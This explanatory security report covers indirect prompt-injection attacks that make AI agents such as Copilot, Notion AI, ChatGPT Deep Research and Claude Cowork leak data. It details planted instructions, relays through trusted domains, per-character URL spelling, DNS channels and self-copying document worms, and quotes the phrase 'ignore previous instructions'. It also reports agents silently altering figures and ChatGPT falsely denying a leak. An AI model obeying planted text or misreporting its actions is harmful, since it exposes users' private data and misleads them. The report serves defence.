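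### Copilot Cowork: a poisoned file of instructions

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that can read almost anything its user can read, send emails, and post messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Users can give it "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* explains that Cowork loads custom skills from the user's OneDrive. Administrators have little oversight of these files, and users often find them online.

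In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack that began with such a file. The user uploaded a skill for reviewing the week's work and later asked Cowork for a review. In five of the skill's 81 lines, the attacker falsely told Cowork that a service could make previews of the documents in the review, and that Cowork had to pass the service a link to each one.

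The links let anyone who had them download the files without logging in. This made the theft much easier, because a link, unlike a long spreadsheet, fits in an image address. Cowork put the links in the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, loading the images sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. These messages can still leak data, because opening one loads images from outside websites, and the user's computer gives the data away when it requests them. Cowork's record of its actions never showed the contents of the message, even when the user clicked to see more.

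PromptArmor ran the attack five times and it worked every time, however the user had worded the request, as long as Cowork used the skill. That rules out a rare fluke, but five trials are too few to show that the attack almost always works. An attack with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty.

In the first tests, Cowork chose automatically between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7. PromptArmor then repeated the attack with the same planted text and Opus 4.7 selected. The theft was worse because the more advanced model searched more thoroughly and leaked more files, including every document from the user's other Cowork sessions that week.

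Cowork is supposed to follow a skill, unlike a price sheet or a résumé. The previous attacks depended on a model mistaking information for instructions, but every line of this file was an instruction, and the model had to recognize that five of them served someone other than the user. A rule to ignore commands in documents cannot help here, because a skill only works if the model follows its commands.

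PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk of the product's design that no single patch would remove. It had separately told Microsoft about a flaw that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly. It mainly advised reducing what each user can access. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but people then have to work on those files in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

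Willison (2026), writing about the report on 26 May, called preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents. The problem is harder with scheduled tasks, since the leak can recur every week. In November, *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reported another demonstration of skill poisoning in Cowork, by a speaker from the security company Altered Security. The scenario starts with a finance chief who, without telling the IT department, has Cowork summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning.

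### Notion AI: an edit that took effect before approval

Notion AI, the assistant in the Notion workspace app, can edit a team's shared documents and tables on request. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reported that Notion saved the assistant's edits before the user approved them.

hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises the demonstration. A recruiter uploads an applicant's résumé as a PDF and has Notion AI update a page that tracks candidates. Hidden text in the résumé makes the assistant add an image to the page, with the tracker's contents in the image's address. Notion shows a warning that asks whether the user trusts the address. By then the browser has already requested the image, so the data leaves even if the user rejects the edit.

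Approval is more awkward for an edit to a live page than for an email. The user has to see the edit to judge it, and in this case displaying it was enough to leak the data. To prevent the leak, Notion would have had to show the proposed edit without loading external content, or hold it back until the user agreed.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* (2025) describes an earlier, similar case, in which a malicious PDF could make the agents in Notion 3.0 leak data. Notion responded by requiring users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. It also let administrators turn off the agents' web access. An approval step can still come too late, as it did in the January attack.

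PromptArmor first reported the January flaw privately through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others. The report was closed as "Not Applicable", according to takira's *Notion AI Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration Through Prompt Injection Attacks*, and PromptArmor then published the attack. In an update on 8 January, PromptArmor explained that HackerOne's staff had apparently assessed the report before it reached Notion, and that Notion acted at once when it learned of the problem. Notion confirmed that the fix, which came after publication, was in production.

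### The Word study: an instruction that copies itself

The attacks described so far ended once the data had been sent out. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, studied what happens when a model writes the attacker's text into a new document. He published the results on his blog, En Klype Salt, on 28 July 2026.

*Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a Word document containing instructions in white, eight-point text. A user drafting a report with Copilot for Word attaches the document as source material. In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's OneDrive for relevant files and can find the poisoned one by itself, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026).

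The hidden text contains two instructions. The first is to alter the draft, and in the demonstration Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. The second is to copy all of the hidden text into the new document, again in white, supposedly to help track sources. Copilot followed both instructions without telling the user.

In an example on En Klype Salt, an employee downloads a market analysis containing hidden text from a trusted but compromised website and uses it to write a financial report. The report comes out wrong and carries the hidden text. A colleague later uses it as a source for another report, which has the same problems. The colleague never saw the market analysis, and the file they used came from inside the company, under the name of an employee who had done nothing wrong.

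Software that spreads this way is called a worm. Måløy cites an earlier one, Morris II, which researchers built to spread between AI email assistants, and says his is among the first publicly demonstrated in documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026) had often seen hidden white text before, but none that copied itself. The worm doesn't need macros, the small programs inside Office files that older document viruses used, as Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes, so blocking macros doesn't stop it.

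How far such a worm would spread depends partly on how often people reuse documents. If colleagues use each infected report as a source for *k* new Copilot drafts, and Copilot copies the hidden text with probability *p*, each infected file produces *k* × *p* new ones on average. The infection tends to grow if that product is above 1 and to die out if it is below. The text could therefore spread if ten people reused each report, even if Copilot copied it only one time in five, but it probably would not if only one person did. Måløy demonstrated the full chain but published no success rate, so outsiders cannot estimate *p*.

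#### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft videos and the exact text of the attack, and at first a 90-day deadline. They extended it twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft released the first fix, a new editing mode called "Edit with Copilot" |
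| 9 April | Måløy found that the original text no longer worked, but that a new version, which altered financial figures, did |
| 8 June | Publication moved to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft released the second fix, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published |

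The first fix blocked the text that Microsoft had been given, but a new version got past it within a week. This isn't surprising, since an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. The second fix relied on a better model to resist the instruction, but the attack then worked on an even better model. Neither upgrade eliminated the vulnerability. They may have made the attack less reliable, but this can't be determined without success rates.

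Måløy writes that the attack still worked on the day he published, with all of Microsoft's fixes in place. Microsoft said in a statement that TechRadar reproduces, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". The two positions conflict less if Microsoft meant only the particular texts it had received. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* (2026) likewise says that the fixes blocked the original versions but not the wider class of attack. Måløy withheld his prompts to avoid helping attackers, which was responsible, but readers therefore have to take his word for the last reproduction. His case is still strong because Microsoft had confirmed the original behaviour.

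Måløy advises users to review a document before giving it to Copilot, but a careful reader can still miss white text on a page. Checking the finished report is more promising, because someone who knows roughly what the figures should be would catch the halved numbers, though not the hidden copy at the end. Måløy also proposes that documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. This wouldn't prevent an infection, but a company could use it to trace one back to the file where it began.

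#### What the series showed about confidentiality

In the Word study, Copilot changed figures and spread the instruction between files, but no private data went to an attacker, so the study did not demonstrate theft. A self-copying instruction could also be written to request data, but Måløy showed no way of sending it out in this study. False figures can still do serious damage if a company uses them to set prices or report earnings.

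Part 1 of the series covered poisoning Copilot's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps between conversations, and part 2 covered emails that contain instructions. According to Måløy's summary of both parts, outside text could influence Copilot's answers and "in some cases, potentially lead to confidentiality impacts". He says that, unlike the Word attack, neither scenario was still exploitable by the time he published part 3. CyberInsider attributes this to Microsoft's fixes.

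Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how a leak through memory could work, and credits Rehberger as the first finder, along with Måløy and another researcher, Gal Zror. In the scenario, a user opens a shared document containing a hidden instruction to send out the user's schedule. The assistant reads the instruction but doesn't act on it. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers it, the assistant stores the attacker's text in its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the schedule. Microsoft calls the scenario hypothetical, though based on patterns in real research, so it is better evidence that Microsoft takes the danger seriously than that anyone has carried out the whole attack.

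Microsoft says it now scans text for planted instructions before Copilot stores it, checks whether each explicit change to memory fits what the user asked for, and records changes in a log that security staff can search. Rehberger separately found flaws in Copilot's memory and data handling, which Microsoft has patched. He describes them in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

Microsoft has since added a more direct control for email. Administrators have been able since August to stop Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the company, according to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026). The setting is off by default. It covers only emails, so it would not keep out a document that a supplier shares.

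## How the data leaves: images, links, emails and other tool calls

A planted instruction can steal data only if some ordinary operation, such as loading an image or sending an email, carries the data to the attacker. Vendors have put controls on most of these channels, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them, often through a permitted operation that nobody had thought of as a way to send data.

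### A read and a send

When the oven company's assistant needs last week's enquiries, the model writes the name of a tool, such as `query_records`, and its arguments, in this case the leads table and a range of dates. The surrounding software attaches a credential, either that of the employee who asked or the agent's own if it has an account, and sends the query to the CRM system. The CRM system checks the credential and returns the rows, which go into the context window. To answer an enquiry, the model writes another call, `send_email`, with a recipient, a subject and a body.

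A theft uses the same two calls the assistant makes every day. One reads existing customers and their prices, and the other sends an email to someone who filled in the enquiry form. The assistant has permission to make both. They amount to theft only because the email contains the query results and a stranger asked for them. A permission check that considers each call separately will allow both.

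The user may see nothing unusual when data leaves. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model a secret, a tool for making web requests, and a web page to summarise that contained a planted instruction to send the secret out. The model sent a request to the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of those the answer on the screen gave no sign of it. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the context window and the model had almost no other instructions, so the 88% is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would leak data. The 95% matters more because it shows how little a user can learn about a leak from the answer alone.

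Results for a bare model may not apply to a finished product. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model called directly through OpenAI's API leaked data in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so they don't say what made the difference.

### Images and links in a displayed answer

Chat assistants usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, links and images. The application turns the Markdown into a web page, and the browser fetches each image from the address in the text. As in ForcedLeak, any data in that address reaches whoever runs the image's server, even if the image is a single grey pixel. A link leaks data only when somebody clicks it.

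An application can remove outside links and images from an answer before displaying it. It can also use a content security policy (CSP), the control that Noma bypassed with an expired domain. A CSP can separately list the domains allowed for images, for scripts and for the connections that scripts make. It is more reliable than searching the text for links because the browser applies the rule when it requests the image, however the model wrote the address. But a list of domains doesn't limit what data an address contains or what the server does with it, and it generally doesn't stop a user from following a link.

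*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, got past both controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack, EchoLeak, started with an email to an employee. The email evaded a Microsoft detector meant to keep planted instructions away from Copilot.

To make Copilot retrieve the email for many questions, Aim Labs filled the email with sections on onboarding, leave of absence and other topics employees ask about, and repeated the instructions in each. The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information from its context window, which could include the conversation so far and any file or message it had fetched, and put it in a web address. They also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee couldn't see where the odd answer came from.

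Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, so Aim Labs could steal data if the employee clicked one. The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load without a click, but the content security policy (CSP) stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's domain.

### Relays on trusted domains

Aim Labs then went through the domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The list Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a site. The researchers looked for a service on one of these domains that would fetch any address it was given. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, required no action from the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the CSP allowed,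 and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. A CSP restricts only the browser, so it did not block the request from Teams.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

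Ravia calls it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, which is doubtful. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that Rehberger reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Ravia also claims, more defensibly, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or severely restricted what the attacker could take.

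Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material and judged which defences would have stopped which steps. They expect a strict CSP, or human review of outside content, to prevent the final leak. They ran no experiments, so their chart of defences should be treated as informed opinion, and it conflicts with their text in one place. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails to answer questions about internal projects, but they mark that kind of restriction in the chart as failing against the leak. The text is surely right, because an instruction that never reaches the model can't affect it.

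The list that Ravia published included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, the security company Varonis used Bing in another attack on Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes the attack, which starts when the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contains an instruction that Copilot's search page passes to the model as if the user had typed it. Because the attack doesn't use a document or form, teaching a model to distrust documents wouldn't help against it.

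Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the subject line of an email. Some services put login codes in the subject line, so it can be valuable by itself. Microsoft also had a control that turned any web code in a finished answer into plain text, which loads nothing. But the page showed the answer piece by piece as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the clean-up began.

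The CSP allowed images from Bing, which can search for pictures similar to one at an address the user supplies. Bing's servers have to fetch that picture to run the search, so they fetched the attacker's address, and the email's title appeared in the attacker's log. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, numbered it CVE-2026-42824, and fixed it.

Varonis says salary data and acquisition plans are also at risk. Its published example took only an email title, but Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions, so theft of this other data is plausible. Varonis advises companies to sanitise answers when they are displayed, and to treat any permitted domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data theft. The second step is sound but hard to follow at a company the size of Microsoft, where a team that adds an image-fetching feature may not know that another team's CSP trusts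 its domain. An assistant that loads no outside images avoids the problem, and one that summarises sales enquiries would lose very little by not loading them.

### Requests from the provider's own servers

A CSP also doesn't help when the agent opens web pages itself. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources, writes a report and can be connected to Gmail. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that also contained a genuine message from human resources. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both. It took the employee's name and home address from the genuine message, added them to a web address given in Radware's email, and opened that address with its browsing tool.

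At first, the agent rejected direct requests for personal data as malicious, and it searched the web for the suspicious URL instead of opening it. After several revisions, Radware had a version of the attack that worked every time in repeated tests, though it doesn't say how many it ran. In this version, the agent encoded the name and address before sending them, so nothing in the request looked like personal data.

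OpenAI's servers made the request, so it never passed through the user's browser or the employer's network, and the employer's security software could not block or record it. Radware found that the agent could open sites without restrictions comparable to ChatGPT's checks on images, so the attacker didn't need a relay. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the publication to 18 September.

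OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, to keep it from adding stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this. The attacker's email supplied a separate, ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order. The attacker could read the data from the sequence of visits, even though no address contained anything private. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

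Claude's tool for fetching web pages had a similar weakness. According to Willison, writing in July 2026, it could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site where each page linked to further pages, one for each letter, and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following these links. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages.

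OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter check. A crawler with no access to conversations records which addresses exist on the public web, and an agent may open only those automatically. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI argues that this is better than a list of trusted sites, because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere. The check also covers the whole address, so it is likely to catch one that ends in a particular customer's phone number, which a public crawler is unlikely to have seen.

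An attacker can still send information by choosing which pages the agent opens. Embrace The Red points out that any fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages already, enough for one per letter and digit. If the attacker has *N* such pages, each visit conveys log₂ *N* bits, or about five bits for 36 pages and ten bits for 1,024. Rehberger suggests forbidding an agent to open the same address more than once in a session. That would make even "Anna" awkward to spell with one page per letter, though an attacker with more pages could assign several to each letter. He still considers OpenAI's check a significant improvement. The figures above support that view, since an attacker who could once send a whole document in a few requests now gets about one character at a time.

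### DNS lookups

A program that can't connect to any website may still be able to look up a domain name. Any data in that name then reaches whoever runs the domain's name server, as in SalesBleed.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that domain-name lookups could carry data out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections there but not these lookups. Check Point encoded conversation data as parts of domain names and reassembled it from the queries that reached its own server. Replies could carry commands back, which gave the researchers remote control of the environment.

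For the attack to work, the user had to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a website offering productivity tips, or use a malicious GPT. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that their makers can share. Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, Check Point's server received the patient's name and the GPT's medical assessment. The user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT answered that it hadn't.

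ChatGPT normally shows an approval request before a GPT sends data to an outside service. Check Point explains that no request appeared here because the model operated on the assumption that the environment couldn't send data out. The denial presumably came from the same false assumption, so asking an assistant whether it has leaked data is an unreliable way to find out.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. An environment with no internet access rarely needs name lookups, so its operator can turn them off or allow them only for a few names. A browser needs them, so this restriction would not have stopped SalesBleed.

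### Emails and chat messages

If an agent can send email, an attacker needs no hidden channel to get data out, as PipeLeak and ShareLeak showed. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* demonstrates the same kind of theft in a sales workflow. An attacker submitted a malicious Google Form, and the workflow emailed them Salesforce records. A guardrail that used a language model to check for such attacks failed to stop it.

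A list of permitted recipients suits an agent that writes only to colleagues, but the oven company's assistant has to answer strangers, and the attacker is one of them. Any list that lets the assistant do its job must therefore include the attacker. The company could instead restrict which records the assistant may use in a reply. It could also have a person approve each email, but this takes staff time, which made approval awkward in the PipeLeak case too.

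Chat messages leak data through link previews, which SalesBleed used in Slack. PromptArmor warns that agents people talk to through messaging apps have the same problem, and found that one of them, OpenClaw, is exposed by default when used with Telegram. Slack lets a program switch off previews for the messages it posts, as Willison (2024) noted, crediting Rehberger. But the developer has to know about the setting and remember to use it.

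### Forms and uploads on permitted services

The relays in EchoLeak and SearchLeak passed data from a trusted domain to an untrusted one. Some trusted services will store the data for the attacker, so no relay is needed.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such a case in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened email containing a planted instruction. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a questionnaire. Google lets a form's creator put answers into a web address, so that a respondent can submit them by opening the link. The instruction made the assistant build such an address for the attacker's form, with the user's emails as the answer, and include it in its reply as an image. When the browser tried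 to load the image, it submitted the form.

The attacker then read the emails in the form's responses. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 in another test. The emails included financial, legal and medical information.

The mistake was to assume that loading an image from a reputable company's domain can't deliver anything to an outsider. No domain on the list was compromised or out of date. Google owned the domain used in the attack, and Superhuman presumably had a reason to permit it. Superhuman's assistant could also open any web page to answer a question, so even with a corrected CSP, an attacker could have skipped the form and sent the data straight to their own server.

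PromptArmor reported the problem to Superhuman on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026, after further fixes. Three months later, PromptArmor found that Codex, an OpenAI agent, could also submit a user's emails to a Google Form. According to *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, PromptArmor reported this on 21 April and OpenAI has since fixed it.

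An attacker can also have the agent upload files to a permitted service. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. (Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a separate product.) Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only a short list of internet domains. The list included Anthropic's programming interface.

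In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of property files and a document that was supposed to explain how to analyse them. The document contained hidden instructions to upload the largest file to Anthropic, using a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork did this without ever asking the user for approval. The virtual machine allowed the connection because Anthropic was a permitted destination, and Anthropic's interface accepted the file because the key was valid. The attacker could then open the file, which included partial Social Security numbers, and ask Claude questions about it.

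PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this test. Claude Opus 4.5 resists planted instructions better, but in a second scenario it uploaded customer records in the same way. Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. After the report on Cowork, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

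A list of domains can't prevent this, because the user's account and the attacker's account are at the same domain. The control has to cover the account as well. For example, the software around the virtual machine could attach the user's key to every request and reject any other key. This works for a service that the vendor runs, but a company would have to arrange something similar for every file-sharing or storage service that its agents can reach. Some lists are also put together carelessly. Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a public site that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

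### Writing where the attacker can read

Data can reach an attacker without leaving the system. Willison (2025) describes an attack by researchers at Cato Networks on Atlassian, the company that makes Jira. An outsider submits a support ticket with a planted instruction. When an employee has an AI agent work on the ticket, the agent uses the employee's access to copy internal data into it. The outsider can then read the data in the replies to their ticket.

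Web filters don't help here, because the agent only edits a record it is allowed to edit. Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply that an outsider could see. A company could also limit the agent to internal notes, if the software reliably keeps them separate from public replies.

Data can leave through shared documents in the same way. If the oven company's assistant can edit the steel supplier's price sheet, an instruction planted in the sheet could make it write a competing supplier's prices into an empty cell. The steel supplier would see them the next time it opened the file.

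### How much each channel can carry

Suppose the oven company has 1,000 customer records of 50 bytes each, enough for a name and an email address. The whole list is 50,000 bytes.

| Exit channel | Data in each message or request | Number needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The whole list | 1 |
| Web address of 2,000 characters | 2,000 bytes | 25 |
| DNS lookup | 125 bytes | 400 |
| Ready-made address for each character | 1 byte | 50,000 |

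These are round figures. Web addresses can't contain certain characters, and a common encoding that avoids them makes the data a third longer, so it would need 34 addresses instead of 25. A domain name can have only about 250 characters, drawn from a small alphabet. Encoding 125 bytes in that alphabet takes 200 characters, which leaves room for the attacker's own domain.

A limit on the number of messages therefore affects each channel very differently. If the company allows 20 per task, an attacker can take 50 records through DNS or 800 through web addresses, but can take everything in the first email. A size limit would work better against email, but a legitimate reply with a brochure attached may be larger than the whole customer list.

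Neither limit protects a small secret. A 16-character password fits in a single DNS lookup, or takes 16 requests at one character each. The loss can also be larger than the number of bytes sent. In the attack on Copilot Cowork, a short link gave the attacker an entire file.

Limiting what the agent reads works for every channel at once. If the assistant can fetch no more than ten customer records per enquiry, no channel can leak more than ten per enquiry. The attacker would have to submit at least 100 enquiries to get the full list, which somebody might notice. But the same limit would prevent the assistant from compiling a monthly sales report, so the company would need different limits for different tasks.

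Many companies have data-loss-prevention (DLP) software, which searches outgoing messages and files for card numbers, passwords, confidential phrases and similar data. A model can evade a simple search by encoding the data, as in ShadowLeak, or by splitting it up. When Lan and colleagues had a model send a secret in four parts, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with requests reaching the attacker's server in 77% of runs instead of 99%.

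Some of the figures that Lan and colleagues report don't make sense. Recognisable data supposedly appeared in the first three requests in only 16% of the split runs, but this can't be lower than the 26% for the first request alone. They also tested two DLP filters, one for keywords and one for random-looking text, and no data got out in 30 runs with either. However, attempts also fell, from 100% to 23% with the keyword filter and to zero with the other. The filters examined requests that the model had already written, so they shouldn't have affected the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when the filter was active, but a model can't adapt to a filter that nobody has told it about. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the test doesn't show that DLP works.

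Their result for a domain allowlist is easier to believe, because the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs and the software blocked it every time. But the attacker's domain wasn't on the list, and the test didn't include a relay like the ones in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, or an allowed site where anyone can store data.

DLP software also has to be in the path of the data. A company's software can't inspect a request from OpenAI's servers, and it may not cover a link preview that Slack fetches. It has the best chance with email, where a hurried attacker would put the whole customer list in one readable message. To catch that message, the software has to inspect email from the company's agents as well as its employees.

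## What has been seen of real attackers

Security researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. To learn what other people are doing, several groups have searched public web pages, emails and criminal forums for planted instructions. They found thousands, but most were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI programs away, and very few were requests for private data.

### What counts as a real attack

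A report that someone has seen an attack "in the wild" may rest on any of four findings:

1. Someone found a planted instruction.
2. A model read it.
3. The model obeyed it.
4. Private data reached the attacker.

The oven company could search its CRM for Monday's planted instruction. A record of what the assistant's queries returned would show whether the instruction had reached the model. Proving that the model followed it is harder, because the company has to connect the instruction to something the assistant did later. To prove theft, the company also needs evidence that the data reached the attacker. Researchers got this easily in many demonstrations because they ran the receiving server and could read its log, but after a real theft through an image request, only the thief has that log.

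Three groups searched the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined about half of one month's edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described cases from its own monitoring. Microsoft studied links in emails, and the email-security companies Barracuda and Proofpoint studied phishing emails and criminal forums.

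| Source | Where and when | Count | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus results from two internet-scanning services | 15,387 planted instructions, 13 of them seeking data | Text found; models obeyed some of it in laboratory tests |
| Google | Web archives from November 2025 to February 2026, with 2–3 billion pages a month | No total; a 32% rise in malicious instructions | Text found |
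| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data; no period or sample size given | 12 cases described | Text found |
| Microsoft | 60 days of AI-related links in email | 50 or slightly more prompts, from 31 companies | Text found |
| Barracuda | One phishing campaign, published October 2026 | Size not given | Text found in an email |
| Proofpoint | Criminal forums, published July 2026 | Four kinds of tool for sale | Tools and samples |

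None of the six documents a theft through a web form or a shared document.

### Planted instructions on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". About half of the matches were not addressed to a model, and many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The matches that were addressed to a model appeared on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl archive, or about one page in 124,000.

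The most common instruction was for AI programs to return random numbers. About 4,000 instructions were meant to stop AI programs from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and another 3,000 were traps to expose automated visitors. In some web forms, for example, the owner tells any AI program filling in the form to include a particular word. Here the form's owner plants the instruction and an outsider's AI program reads it, which is the reverse of the attack on the oven company.

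Of the 13 instructions aimed at obtaining data, nine targeted the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted other secrets. Google also found few instructions aimed at theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. But Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten instructions from live websites, including attempts to steal API keys.

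More of the clearly criminal examples involved fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Some were in invisible text, and others were in code that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded, presumably to get past an early scan. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use.

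Unit 42 describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but its evidence shows only that people are publishing such prompts. It has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates each case by what the prompt's writer requested. It therefore rates a request for a company's contact data, placed in the footer of a personal website, as "critical".

Google's 32% increase over three months is also hard to interpret without a total, since it could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their own work. That seems likely, but the 32% figure adds little evidence for it.

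#### What a web search misses

Searches for known phrases find clumsy attacks more easily than skillful ones. An instruction worded as a customer's questions, like the one in ForcedLeak, could contain none of them. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording, so its finding that attackers showed little sophistication is partly a result of how it searched.

A thief also has little reason to use a public web page. Someone who wants the oven company's price list needs its assistant to read the instruction, and the enquiry form delivers it there directly. A web page reaches whichever agents happen to visit, which better suits a prank or an advertisement. Common Crawl doesn't include what strangers type into a company's form, because that text goes into a private database. It also skips pages that require a login, so it would miss most shared workspaces.

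Most people who write instructions on web pages also differ from form attackers. Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 78% came from site operators writing on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job postings, and only 1.4% came from visitors, for example in comments. The last two groups are the closest to a form attack, because an outsider puts text into someone else's system.

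#### From found to obeyed

Many of these instructions may never reach a model. About half were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An application that gives its model only the text of the page leaves out the headers.

Khodayari and colleagues tested what happens when a model does receive the text. They chose 100 planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden. Part of this difference arose because HTML pages are long, and some models ran out of room before producing a usable summary.

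Small models did worst, following the page's instructions 8% of the time on plain text. The commercial models followed them in five of 800 runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

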